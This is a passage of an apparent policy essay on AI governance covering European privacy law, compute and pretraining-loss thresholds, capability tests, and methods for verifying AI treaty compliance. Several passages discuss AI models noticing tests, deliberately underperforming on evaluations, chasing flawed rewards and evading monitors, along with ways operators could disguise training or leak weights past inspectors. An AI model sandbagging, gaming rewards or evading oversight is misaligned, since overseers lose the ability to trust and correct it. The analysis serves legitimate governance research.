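European courts rely less on fixed categories such as prior restraint and more on proportionality, the test of whether a measure limits a right more than its purpose justifies. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life and correspondence. A government may interfere only if its law is clear, its aim is legitimate, and the interference is "necessary in a democratic society".

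The European Court of Human Rights applied this test to mass surveillance in *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021). Britain had been intercepting large amounts of internet traffic and searching it for material of interest to its intelligence services. The court held that governments may use bulk interception, and gave them wide discretion to decide that national security requires it. But it also held that privacy needs protection at every stage, from collecting messages to having an analyst read them, and that the intrusion becomes more serious as the process advances.

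The court required "end-to-end safeguards". An independent body must authorise the operation at the start, officials must assess at each stage whether their actions are necessary and proportionate, and independent reviewers must be able to check the operation while it runs and afterwards. The British system failed partly because a government minister approved the interception warrants. Warrant applications also did not describe the kinds of search terms that analysts would use, and officials needed no prior internal approval for terms linked to a particular person.

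An automated review of researchers' code could more easily be designed to pass this test than to satisfy the Fourth Amendment. An independent tribunal would approve the program and the types of violation it looks for, and a second decision would be required before a person read anyone's files. However, the judgment concerned interception for foreign intelligence, and a government that routinely read its own scientists' work would have to explain why voluntary reports or inspections of large data centres were not enough.

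Scientific freedom has separate protection in the European Union. Article 13 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights requires that scientific research be "free of constraint" and that academic freedom be respected. Article 52 allows limits on this right if they are set out in law, preserve its essence, and are necessary for and proportionate to a genuine public interest. The charter binds EU institutions, but it binds member states only when they apply EU law, so a purely national security programme might fall outside it.

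A rule requiring researchers to register a few dangerous kinds of experiment could meet these conditions. A ban on all work that makes general-purpose AI more efficient would be much harder to defend, because it would close off most of a scientific field. The EU's AI Act avoids much of the conflict by including a research exemption.

European human rights law may allow more restraints on publication than US law does. In *Observer and Guardian v. United Kingdom* (1991), the European Court of Human Rights said that the European Convention on Human Rights does not prohibit prior restraints, but that they call for "the most careful scrutiny". Britain had banned newspapers from reporting the memoirs of a former intelligence officer. The court accepted the ban for the period before the book was published in the United States, but not afterwards. A ban on publishing an algorithm would face the same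 difficulty once the algorithm was available abroad, and it can spread around the world in minutes.

### What a threshold changes

A threshold makes a monitoring regime easier to defend in court, mostly on searches and proportionality. A government that inspects five to ten companies can give each one notice, a hearing and a right to challenge demands. It can also argue that these companies form a distinct and dangerous industry, which would be hard to argue about everyone who studies machine learning. European courts would count the narrower scope in the government's favour when weighing proportionality.

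The reporting duties that usually come with a threshold are also easier to defend, because they don't stop companies from publishing research. A company could still argue that the state is forcing it to speak, though American courts often let governments require factual information from businesses.

The benefit is smaller if the government wants to suppress an idea. An order forbidding OpenAI to publish a training algorithm is a prior restraint even if the law covers only OpenAI and four competitors. The government would still have to prove direct, immediate and irreparable damage. It might rarely need such an order, because leading companies already keep many of their best methods secret for commercial reasons.

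A threshold can weaken the government's argument. Courts ask whether a law that restricts speech covers too little as well as too much. Suppose a law stopped large companies from publishing efficient training methods but let universities publish the same ones. Because small teams produce many of these methods, the law would leave much of the supposed danger in place, and a judge might reasonably doubt that the government considered the methods catastrophic. Extending the ban to universities would address that doubt, but it would restrict the researchers whose speech courts are most likely to protect.

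## Whether thresholds catch the dangerous work

A threshold is useful only if the work above it is more dangerous than the work below it. Most thresholds in law and in the draft treaties are set in training operations, and developers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation. The number of operations chosen as a threshold this year will therefore be enough to train a more capable model next year.

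### How fast a compute limit goes out of date

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to predict text equally well had been falling by a factor of about three each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and other co-authors, December 2025), which combines scores on many tests, put the gain at about sixfold a year. Test scores also reflect improvements that developers make after pre-training, which may partly explain the higher figure.

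A limit meant to hold capability constant has to fall at the same rate:

limit after *t* years = original limit ÷ (yearly gain)ᵗ

Both draft treaties ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and MIRI's draft leaves clusters of up to sixteen H100s unmonitored. The table shows how far the FLOP limit would have to fall, and how long sixteen H100s running at 40% of full speed would take to reach it.

| Years after signing | Limit at threefold gains | Time on 16 H100s | Limit at sixfold gains | Time on 16 H100s |
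|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 5 years | 10²⁴ | 5 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 600 days | 1.7 × 10²³ | 300 days |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 200 days | 2.8 × 10²² | 50 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 67 days | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 8 days |

At the sixfold rate, the ban would have to start below 10²² FLOP, where MIRI's draft does not yet require any monitoring. If the thresholds stayed the same, a small group could train a model in eight days that was as capable as those the treaty had banned three years earlier, without having to tell anyone. To keep the original five-year delay, the authority would have to shrink the permitted cluster to about three-fifths of one H100, or less than a tenth of one at the faster rate. Some gaming graphics cards already exceed the lower figure. Both rates come from years when anybody could do AI research, so they would probably be lower under a treaty that restricted it.

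A count of training operations also misses improvements that need little new training. A developer can let a finished model work longer on each problem, run many copies together or give it better software tools. A group can also start from someone else's published model. Anyone with DeepSeek-R1's weights, for example, can train it further using a tiny fraction of the original compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists such fine-tuning as a way around a compute threshold, along with distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's answers.

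The computer scientist Sara Hooker made the general objection in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that thresholds as governments had set them would probably fail to reduce the risk. The standard reply, from Heim and Koessler, is that compute is only a first filter and regulators can revise the threshold, an argument that supports reporting duties better than a ban.

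Revising the threshold is also hard because regulators want two things from it that no single number can provide. One is to cover only the newest and largest models. Ansari notes that the compute used for frontier systems has doubled about every six months, or quadrupled each year, and at that rate a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to rise to 6.4 × 10²⁶ after three years. The other is to keep covering every model with the abilities that first worried the legislature, which would require lowering the threshold to 3.7 × 10²³ over the same period, even at the slower rate of algorithmic progress.

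Current proposals would move the thresholds in opposite directions. One group of researchers cited by Ansari recommends raising the EU's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. Since June 2026 Anthropic has wanted American law to lower its threshold for large developers from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Ansari points out that EU law has no formula for adjusting its threshold automatically, so every revision would reopen this argument.

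### Frontier models below the legal line

In December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, and Sam McCandlish, its chief architect, disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold used in American law. Many had used far less, and outsiders had generally overestimated the totals.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to identify frontier models. At least one Claude model appears to have exceeded it, so Anthropic is probably still covered. But a company that kept all its models just below the threshold would not have to file frontier reports, however capable those models were. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, even with no limit on how fast it did its research.

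GPT-5 had already used less pre-training compute than the model before it, according to an Epoch AI estimate reported in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch AI's researchers expected GPT-6 to return to the old trend, partly because companies needed time to build larger data centres. So the largest runs may well keep growing, but Anthropic's disclosure shows that a company can keep up without them, and one such company is enough to make the threshold unreliable.

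Anthropic had a reason to publicise this, since it supports the company's campaign for a lower threshold. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would again cover many of the missing models for a while, but a tenfold reduction offsets only about two years of progress if gains are threefold a year, and less than sixteen months if they are sixfold.

A company's total compute remains a good sign of whether it is at the frontier. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, artificial data and reinforcement learning. But the link between a model's abilities and the size of the single training run that produced it has weakened. This favours Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold based on a company's annual research spending, which would cover Anthropic whether its next model took 10²⁵ operations or 10²⁷.

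### Where better methods come from

Even so, compute limits might slow the discovery of better methods. The two main studies of this question seem to conflict.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, by Peter Barnett of MIRI, estimates how much computing went into the research behind 36 pre-training innovations. For each one, Barnett added up the estimated operations used to train every model in the paper that introduced it. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips. The experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, 1/250 of the level at which monitoring of training would begin under MIRI's draft.

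A cap on total operations at the amount used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019, would have stopped only about half of the innovations, the same share as a cap of eight H100s. A quarter of the innovations used a negligible number of operations, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and could be checked without training a whole model. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, which divides a model among many chips, used almost no operations but needed about as much computing speed as fifty H100s, so MIRI's limit of sixteen chips would have caught it even though a limit on operations would not.

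Leaving out the negligible cases, the number of operations used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued until 2028, the medians would reach 10²⁴ FLOP and about a thousand H100s, and the treaties' limits might then slow research considerably. But researchers used more compute partly because they had more, and Barnett expects them to use less if it became scarce. His sample also leaves out post-training and the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

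*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) examines how much algorithmic innovations improved training efficiency. An earlier estimate put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations from small models and measured how much worse the models became. Those innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and others described in the literature added less than another factor of ten. The combined gain is under a hundredfold, which leaves most of the estimated progress unexplained.

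They found much of the rest by training models of different sizes. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older network design, grew with compute. Extending this trend to large models let them explain a 6,930-fold gain, mostly from the switch from LSTMs to transformers. Small models had therefore improved much more slowly than the headline figure implied, since a hundredfold gain over eleven years is only about 1.5-fold a year.

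The results suggest different conclusions because Barnett measured how much compute it took to find an idea, while Gundlach and colleagues measured the benefit of using it. Barnett also gave every innovation equal weight, whether it saved 5% of the compute or nearly all of it. The transformer is consistent with both results, because it took little compute to invent but was far more useful to developers who later had the compute for enormous training runs.

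A threshold on training would therefore probably miss the next advance like the transformer when it is invented, but could catch the large runs that make it dangerous. The five university researchers with eight chips might measure a twofold saving and have no idea that it would be tenfold at the frontier. The work of Gundlach and colleagues also suggests that the table of falling limits is too pessimistic about very small projects, since a hidden group with a few chips would miss the gains that appear only at scale. That reassurance rests heavily on one design change, however, and the next important method might help small models just as much as large ones.

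### Limiting pretraining loss

Regulators could also measure a model's pretraining loss instead of the inputs to its training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it gave the correct token a probability *p*, its error is −ln *p*. The pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average error over text the model has not seen before. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69, and at a probability of 0.6 the loss would fall to 0.51.

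OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed loss as an industry-wide measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argues that most modern AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor, so tracking the predictor is the best way to follow progress. Under his proposal, developers would agree on "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The advance required to cross a limit would be concrete, such as a successor to today's programs that monitor a model's written reasoning.

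Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures for loss on text from its codebase. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). He expects further transformative abilities at 0.68–0.70 but says he does not know what they will be.

OpenAI may soon reach a loss of 0.70. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. OpenAI's unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732. A successor would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at the new rate, compared with almost a year and a half at the old one. However, there are few data points,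 and OpenAI acknowledges that the test text is a small sample.

Loss has a big advantage over compute as a threshold because it reflects improvements in algorithms and data. It also remains informative after many ordinary tests have become too easy, and developers know it before they start reinforcement learning. Kaplan, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, agrees that loss tracks what a model can do much better than its training compute does, but he thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

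**Loss misses what reinforcement learning adds.** Kaplan compared models' losses with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. 机器之心 gives the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
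| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measure loss on different text and in different units, so losses can be compared only within a company. A limit of 0.90 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. The public scores in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* show the same pattern, so it does not depend on Anthropic's own testing: about 128–130 for versions of GPT-4o, 137 for GPT-4.5, 142 for o1 and 147 for o3. Mowshowitz also notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. For most of that time, a limit on loss would have detected very little of the company's progress.

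In November Vladimir Ivanov estimated how much such a limit could achieve. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, he fitted an equation to 19 openly available reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, predicting each model's capability score from its base model's loss and its release date. With loss held constant, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. A cap on loss would therefore at most halve the rate of progress, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75% of the original rate remaining. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies. It may also overstate the slowdown, because companies that could no longer improve their pre-training would put more effort into everything else.

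**A developer can make its loss look worse.** It has a reason to do so under a limit on loss, because a higher loss lets it continue. It could change how it ends pre-training, train partly towards a different objective, or leave a mismatch between the test text and the model's usual data. None of these has to weaken the finished product, and customers do not pay for a low loss. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produced the letter Z would have an infinite loss but could still be extremely capable. Making a model do worse on capability tests has a bigger downside for the company, because it has to sell a worse product or lie about the one it has.

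Even honest companies would have trouble sharing one limit. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word. Each token is then easier to predict, so Anthropic would seem closer than OpenAI to a limit on loss per token. This problem looks solvable. Ivanov adjusted for the differences among his open models and got much the same result whether he measured loss on code, web pages or other text. Evaluators inside the companies could run one agreed test on secret text, though they would still need to look for deliberate changes in training.

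**A cap on pre-training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.** Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous than pre-training. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, and if even one has a badly designed reward, heavy training can teach the model to chase scores. He reports that among four recent Claude models, those with stronger pre-training behaved better in automated audits. The misconduct score, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

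Four models from one company are weak evidence, and Kaplan concedes that Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested. Models with lower loss carry their own risk because they can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. This is a large part of why Pachocki wants to limit pre-training. Neither chief scientist has shown that his preferred order is safer, but Kaplan is surely right that companies would move their effort to whatever the rule did not restrict.

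He would keep loss as an early warning and add other measurements. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) lists these as a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade the programs that monitor it, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Embedded evaluators would check these measurements. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) similarly argues that the share of development work done by AI deserves at least as much attention as model performance. Pachocki had already allowed for "other measurements", so the two companies disagree mainly about how much weight to give loss.

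### Tests that wear out

A capability score captures what loss misses, but the tests behind it soon become too easy. The newsletter Understanding AI describes this happening to MMLU, a widely used exam covering many subjects. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score much above 93% legitimately. Companies have since stopped reporting MMLU scores. An index such as Epoch AI's can replace old tests with harder ones, as long as people keep writing them.

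Thresholds become hard to apply when a model passes every test. A low score on a good test suggests that a model lacks an ability, at least for now, but a perfect score doesn't show how much more the model can do than the test requires. AI companies often justify releasing a model by arguing that its abilities stay below some dangerous level, and *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* warns that they may soon have no tests left that could support this argument. The post suggests using unsolved problems, which have no answers for a model to memorise. But failing one is little evidence that a model is safe, because every human expert has failed it too.

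Abilities in AI research are a particular worry because Amodei and Kaplan most want to track them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. Their evidence comes from public models, and companies have stronger ones. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 in November, when its best released model scored 179.4. That gap is larger than the improvement from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. A capability threshold that applied only on release would let the company use the stronger model in its own research for months.

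A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Most of the concern so far has been about tests of behaviour, where a model that suspects an audit can follow the rules more carefully than it would during real work. This makes Fable 5.2's good score hard to interpret. The same awareness could undermine a capability threshold if a model deliberately did badly on a test of, say, hacking. It could do so without being instructed to, if it learned during training that high scores in certain subjects lead to restrictions. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of both tests and training as loss falls, and current auditing methods to work less well.

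Evaluators can make tests look more like ordinary work, or train a model on the tested skill to see whether its score jumps. They can also compare the score with the model's loss. A model with a very low loss and a surprisingly poor score would deserve a closer look. Both numbers are worth collecting because they fail in different ways. A developer can distort the loss, but the model itself can do so less easily, since evaluators can measure the loss before reinforcement learning has taught the model to pursue rewards.

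A regulator could require extra precautions when either a model's loss or its capability score crosses a set limit. On OpenAI's past models, a loss limit of 0.90 and a capability limit of 145 would have caught both GPT-4.5 and o3. Using both limits would also cause more false alarms, and GPT-4.5 might have been one.

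## Whether compliance can be checked without reading everything

Compute thresholds rely on figures that developers calculate themselves. Ansari found that the European Union, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to confirm those figures. To check the figures itself, a government would have to look inside the data centre, which may hold trade secrets, military secrets and customers' private conversations.

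An inspector who could read all of a company's code, data and model weights could judge fairly well whether it was obeying the rules, but could also steal its best model. Showing the inspector only the electricity bill would prevent theft but reveal very little. This tradeoff is worst between rival states. Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) point out in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* that explosives work just as well after a rival has counted them, whereas cyber weapons get almost all their value from secrecy.

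Engineers can ease the dilemma by designing checks that give a reliable answer and reveal little else. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that most of the methods they examined needed years of development, but that inspectors with more physical access could often make up for the missing technology. A treaty signed soon would therefore have to be more intrusive than one signed after several years of engineering.

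### Four questions for an inspector

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into four questions:

- Did the operator really do the work it declared?
- Did the declared work obey the rules?
- Did the known data centres also do something undeclared?
- Are there data centres that nobody has declared?

A government that wanted to cheat would exploit whichever question inspectors were worst at answering, so the regime is only about as strong as its weakest check. Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work can help with all four questions, while the main technical methods mostly help with the first three.

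| Method | What the inspector learns | What stays hidden | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips | Where each chip is and who owns it | Everything the chip does | Counts and cameras could start now; remote checks need more secure chips |
| Measuring power | Whether the work looks like training | The model, code, data and purpose | Tested on one real chip and on simulated data centres |
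| Tapping the network | Fingerprints of the traffic | The traffic itself | A design and a simulation |
| Rerunning a sample | Whether declared work is genuine | Weights, code and data, if the shared facility is secure | Needs shared facilities and better tests for fakes |
| Checks inside chips | A signed record of what ran | Depends on the design; potentially almost everything else | Early versions exist but probably would not withstand a state |
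| Automated review | A pass, a fail or a specific violation | Everything the program does not flag | Pilots of confidential safety tests |

### Following chips from the factory

A register of AI chips could begin at the factory, because few companies make the essential parts. TSMC produces almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the fast memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that an authority could use this concentration to follow every new AI chip through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre.

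Inspectors would count the chips at a site and install cameras to show that none had left. They could also check a chip's location without a visit by having it answer signals from servers around the world, since the delay in each reply limits how far the chip can be from that server. But the chip would sign its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

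Locations are much less sensitive than models. Baker and colleagues note that even the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

### Measuring power and network traffic

During training, thousands of chips calculate at high power, then use less power while they exchange results, repeating this cycle about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a meter on a data centre's main supply could detect this cycle. In simulations, their program detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them, with a false-alarm rate of 1% for each five-minute reading.

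A compliant data centre would still set off about three false alarms a day at that rate, so it makes sense to judge a whole day's readings together. Kimpson and colleagues tried eight ways of hiding a run. The most effective was to vary the amount of work in each cycle drastically, but the program still detected at least 87% of such runs over a day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small training experiments, this method also took 93–267% more compute to reach the same loss.

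These results are encouraging, but they come from a simulated data centre. A single main job uses 90% of the centre's AI power, so the results provide little evidence about a small training run hidden behind a lot of inference. Some other workloads with a regular cycle also trigger the alarm.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings as it ran 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their program distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. It recognised training mainly by the brief dip in power when the chip updates the model's weights.

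The researchers then disguised training as inference in four ways, each of which slowed training by 28–69%. The program caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, even when it had not seen that disguise before. The fourth mixed small weight updates into ordinary inference, and the detection rate fell to 48–88%, depending on the model. Adding a rule to check for the dip in power raised the rate to at least 98%, but the researchers designed that rule for this disguise, so a new disguise might evade detection more often.

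Putting a probe on every chip would require access to the machines and perhaps millions of probes. Using the chips' own sensors would be cheaper. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used these sensors to detect training disguised in twenty ways. Their accuracy averaged 98.2%, though it was only 42.6% on the hardest disguise. But the operator's software reports the readings, so a dishonest operator could replay old ones.

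Inspectors could also monitor the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that copies the traffic and turns each batch into a hash. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data, and nobody can practically recover the data from it. The inspector receives only the hashes and can later choose some at random. The operator must then produce the original data for those hashes in a secure facility, where a computer checks that the data matches them and fits the declared work.

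If an operator has misreported a fraction *f* of its records and the inspector checks *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ.

With one false record in a thousand, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of finding one, however much traffic there is.

The device would rewrite message headers and even out message timing, since an operator could hide information in either. The models' answers are harder to deal with because they can vary slightly when a computer repeats the same calculation, and an operator could use this variation to smuggle out about 0.1 bits per token. In the worst case, a data centre with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

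### Rerunning a sample of the declared work

An inspector can check an operator's declaration by repeating part of the work. In the plan by Baker and colleagues, the operator declares the models, data and code it used, and a separate cluster reruns randomly chosen segments to see whether the results match. The inspector's side supplies and secures the cluster's chips, which prevents the operator from falsifying the result. The operator's side controls what leaves the building and lets out only a short verdict.

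An operator might still be able to fake a training record that passes a partial rerun, and researchers need better tests to catch this. Rerunning also cannot detect work that the operator didn't declare. Inspectors would look for undeclared work by comparing the declared jobs with the chips' total capacity, as Dean and Larsen's compute accounts do for a company.

The comparison has to be very precise if the threshold is low. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 H100s and inspectors can account for 95% of the chips' time. At 40% of full speed, the other 5% could perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which the ban in the draft treaties begins, in about six days. If inspectors could account for 99%, it would take a month. Baker and colleagues expect methods that measure chips from outside to leave significant margins of error, so these methods suit a high threshold much better than a low one like MIRI's.

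### Building the checks into chips

A chip could record its own work more precisely. A feature called secure boot ensures that it runs only approved system software, which could sign a certificate stating what code, data and model produced each result. Another feature, Confidential Computing, lets an agreed program use two parties' secrets without revealing them to each other. Nvidia and other chip designers have introduced or announced versions of Confidential Computing. Britain's AI Security Institute has used some of these in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

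Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions are secure enough for a treaty. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after making the chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Chips could also count their operations. The H100 already has counters, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against someone determined to cheat. One alternative would spread 10,000 small security circuits across each chip, using less than 1% of its transistors. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would most need, including secure counters, were the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that reaching wide use would take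 another four years. Ansari thinks it would be enough for tampering to leave evidence, which is more realistic than making a chip that nobody can tamper with.

Some chip designs could block forbidden work. That would make a treaty easier to enforce, but whoever controlled the blocking mechanism might be able to shut down a rival's data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

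### Automated review

Scher's proposed code reviewer would read everything and report only violations. Inspectors could examine models and data in the same way inside a secure shared cluster. Each pass or fail reveals only one bit, so a thousand tests would reveal at most a thousand bits, far fewer than the roughly eight trillion bits in the weights of the largest openly available models.

The inspector and the operator would have trouble agreeing on how much the operator may know about the tests. An operator that knows them in advance can prepare its model or records to pass, but one that doesn't may fear that the inspector has designed them to extract secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest letting the operator examine the program that runs the tests and limit what it outputs, while the questions stay secret.

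Automated review protects secrets best when its result is clear. If the result is ambiguous, inspectors might ask for an explanation, start a focused investigation or demand more intrusive checks, and an honest operator could end up revealing much of what the review was meant to protect.

### Serving old models without training new ones

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows limits on the connections between chips, intended for data centres that may keep running existing chatbots but may not train new models. Scher and Thiergart consider such limits especially promising because inspectors would not have to see any code.

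When many chips train a large model together, they have to share gradients, the corrections they have calculated for the model's weights. This requires them to exchange more data than serving customers does, since a group of chips serving customers mainly has to receive questions and send answers. Inspectors could therefore divide the data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside.

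As a rough estimate, if each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second and each token travels with 200 bytes of packaging, a group of chips has to send about 50 megabytes a second. The gradients for a model with 100 billion weights take up 200 gigabytes at two bytes each. Sending them once over the same connection would take more than an hour, while a normal training run repeats its cycle about once a second. Developers are learning to train with less communication, so a real limit would need a safety margin.

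The limit would not stop a group from training a smaller model by itself. At 40% of full speed, 128 H100s could reach 10²² FLOP in a little over two days and 10²⁴ in about seven and a half months. The full set of checks might therefore work like this:

1. Inspectors count the chips, confirm how the cables connect them, and install cameras to detect later changes.
2. A power meter on each group looks for the rhythm of training.
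3. A network tap records hashes of the questions and answers.
4. A secure cluster reruns a random sample with the declared models. If the answers match, the existing models probably produced them.
5. If doubts remain, the operator switches the chips off and inspectors confirm that they stay off.

The inspector would learn the number of chips, how much power they use, and whether the samples matched. The power readings would also show roughly how busy the service was. No inspector would need to read the weights, the code or a customer's conversation. But the operator would have to store those conversations for as long as the treaty required, in case an inspector chose one to check. Customers could no longer choose a service that deletes everything, and more data would be at risk of theft.

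These checks would probably catch a large pre-training run. They would be less reliable at catching fine-tuning that changes few weights, as in the disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp found hardest to detect. Reinforcement learning may also be hard to spot, because the model spends much of the run producing answers, as it does when serving customers.

### Why research is harder to check

An AI model can do forbidden research without a training run. A model designing a better training algorithm uses power and sends text in much the same way as one planning a holiday. Rerunning the job would only confirm that the declared model wrote the answer. A person or a program has to read what the model wrote to find the violation.

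The scan of requests and replies that Scher proposes would check compliance without anyone having to read everything. Companies already scan for other kinds of misuse, so he expects they could add AI research with little difficulty. It would be much harder to prove to an outside inspector that the scan covered everything.

The number of false alarms would also be a problem. At full capacity, the 200,000-chip data centre in Cankaya and colleagues' example would produce 400 million tokens a second. If an average exchange had 1,000 tokens, that would be about 35 billion exchanges a day. A program that wrongly flagged only one in a million would flag about 35,000 a day. A second program could sort through them, but inspectors would have to read at least some of the rest.

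A treaty could instead let chips run only approved models that are unable to do AI research. But tests could not prove that a model lacks this ability, and the chips would have to prove which model they were running. The closest precedent Scher gives is software meant to stop people from copying digital media, which has a poor record.

Experiments leave more physical evidence than ideas because they usually involve training a model. If the five university researchers tested their method in a monitored data centre, a power probe might detect the training, but someone would still have to read their code to learn that the method was new.

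A regime that limits only large training runs could therefore do most of its checking without reading much, while a ban on research would require a lot of reading, though programs might do most of it. Emery‑Xu and colleagues similarly expect an authority to detect violations of computing limits more reliably if it prohibits an easily identified class of activity, such as any use of computing power above a set level, than if it has to separate acceptable from unacceptable uses.

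### Chips that nobody has declared

Even perfect checks on known data centres would not reveal a secret one. Koopmanschap and Barten examined Epoch AI's figures for 20.2 million AI chips. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them, but had identified the buildings for only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster, though it is not evidence that one exists.

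Large sites are much easier to detect than small ones. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which looks out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container, and at 40% of full speed they could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under ten months.

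These estimates assume that the owner isn't trying to hide the site. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the largest would be hard to hide. Ten thousand H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can, but nobody outside the agencies knows how much smaller.

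Tracking new chips would at least stop the hidden stock from growing, which is a good reason to start before a treaty is needed. But better algorithms could still make the existing stock more useful. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave consumer graphics cards out of their analysis, and those would matter more if training needed less computing power.

Baker and colleagues doubt that any regime could hold back a given capability indefinitely. They would use verification to oversee the newest and largest systems, so that societies have time to understand them and build defences before others catch up. They consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. This aim is more modest than MIRI's, and the technical evidence supports it much better.

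### Less monitoring under an international monopoly

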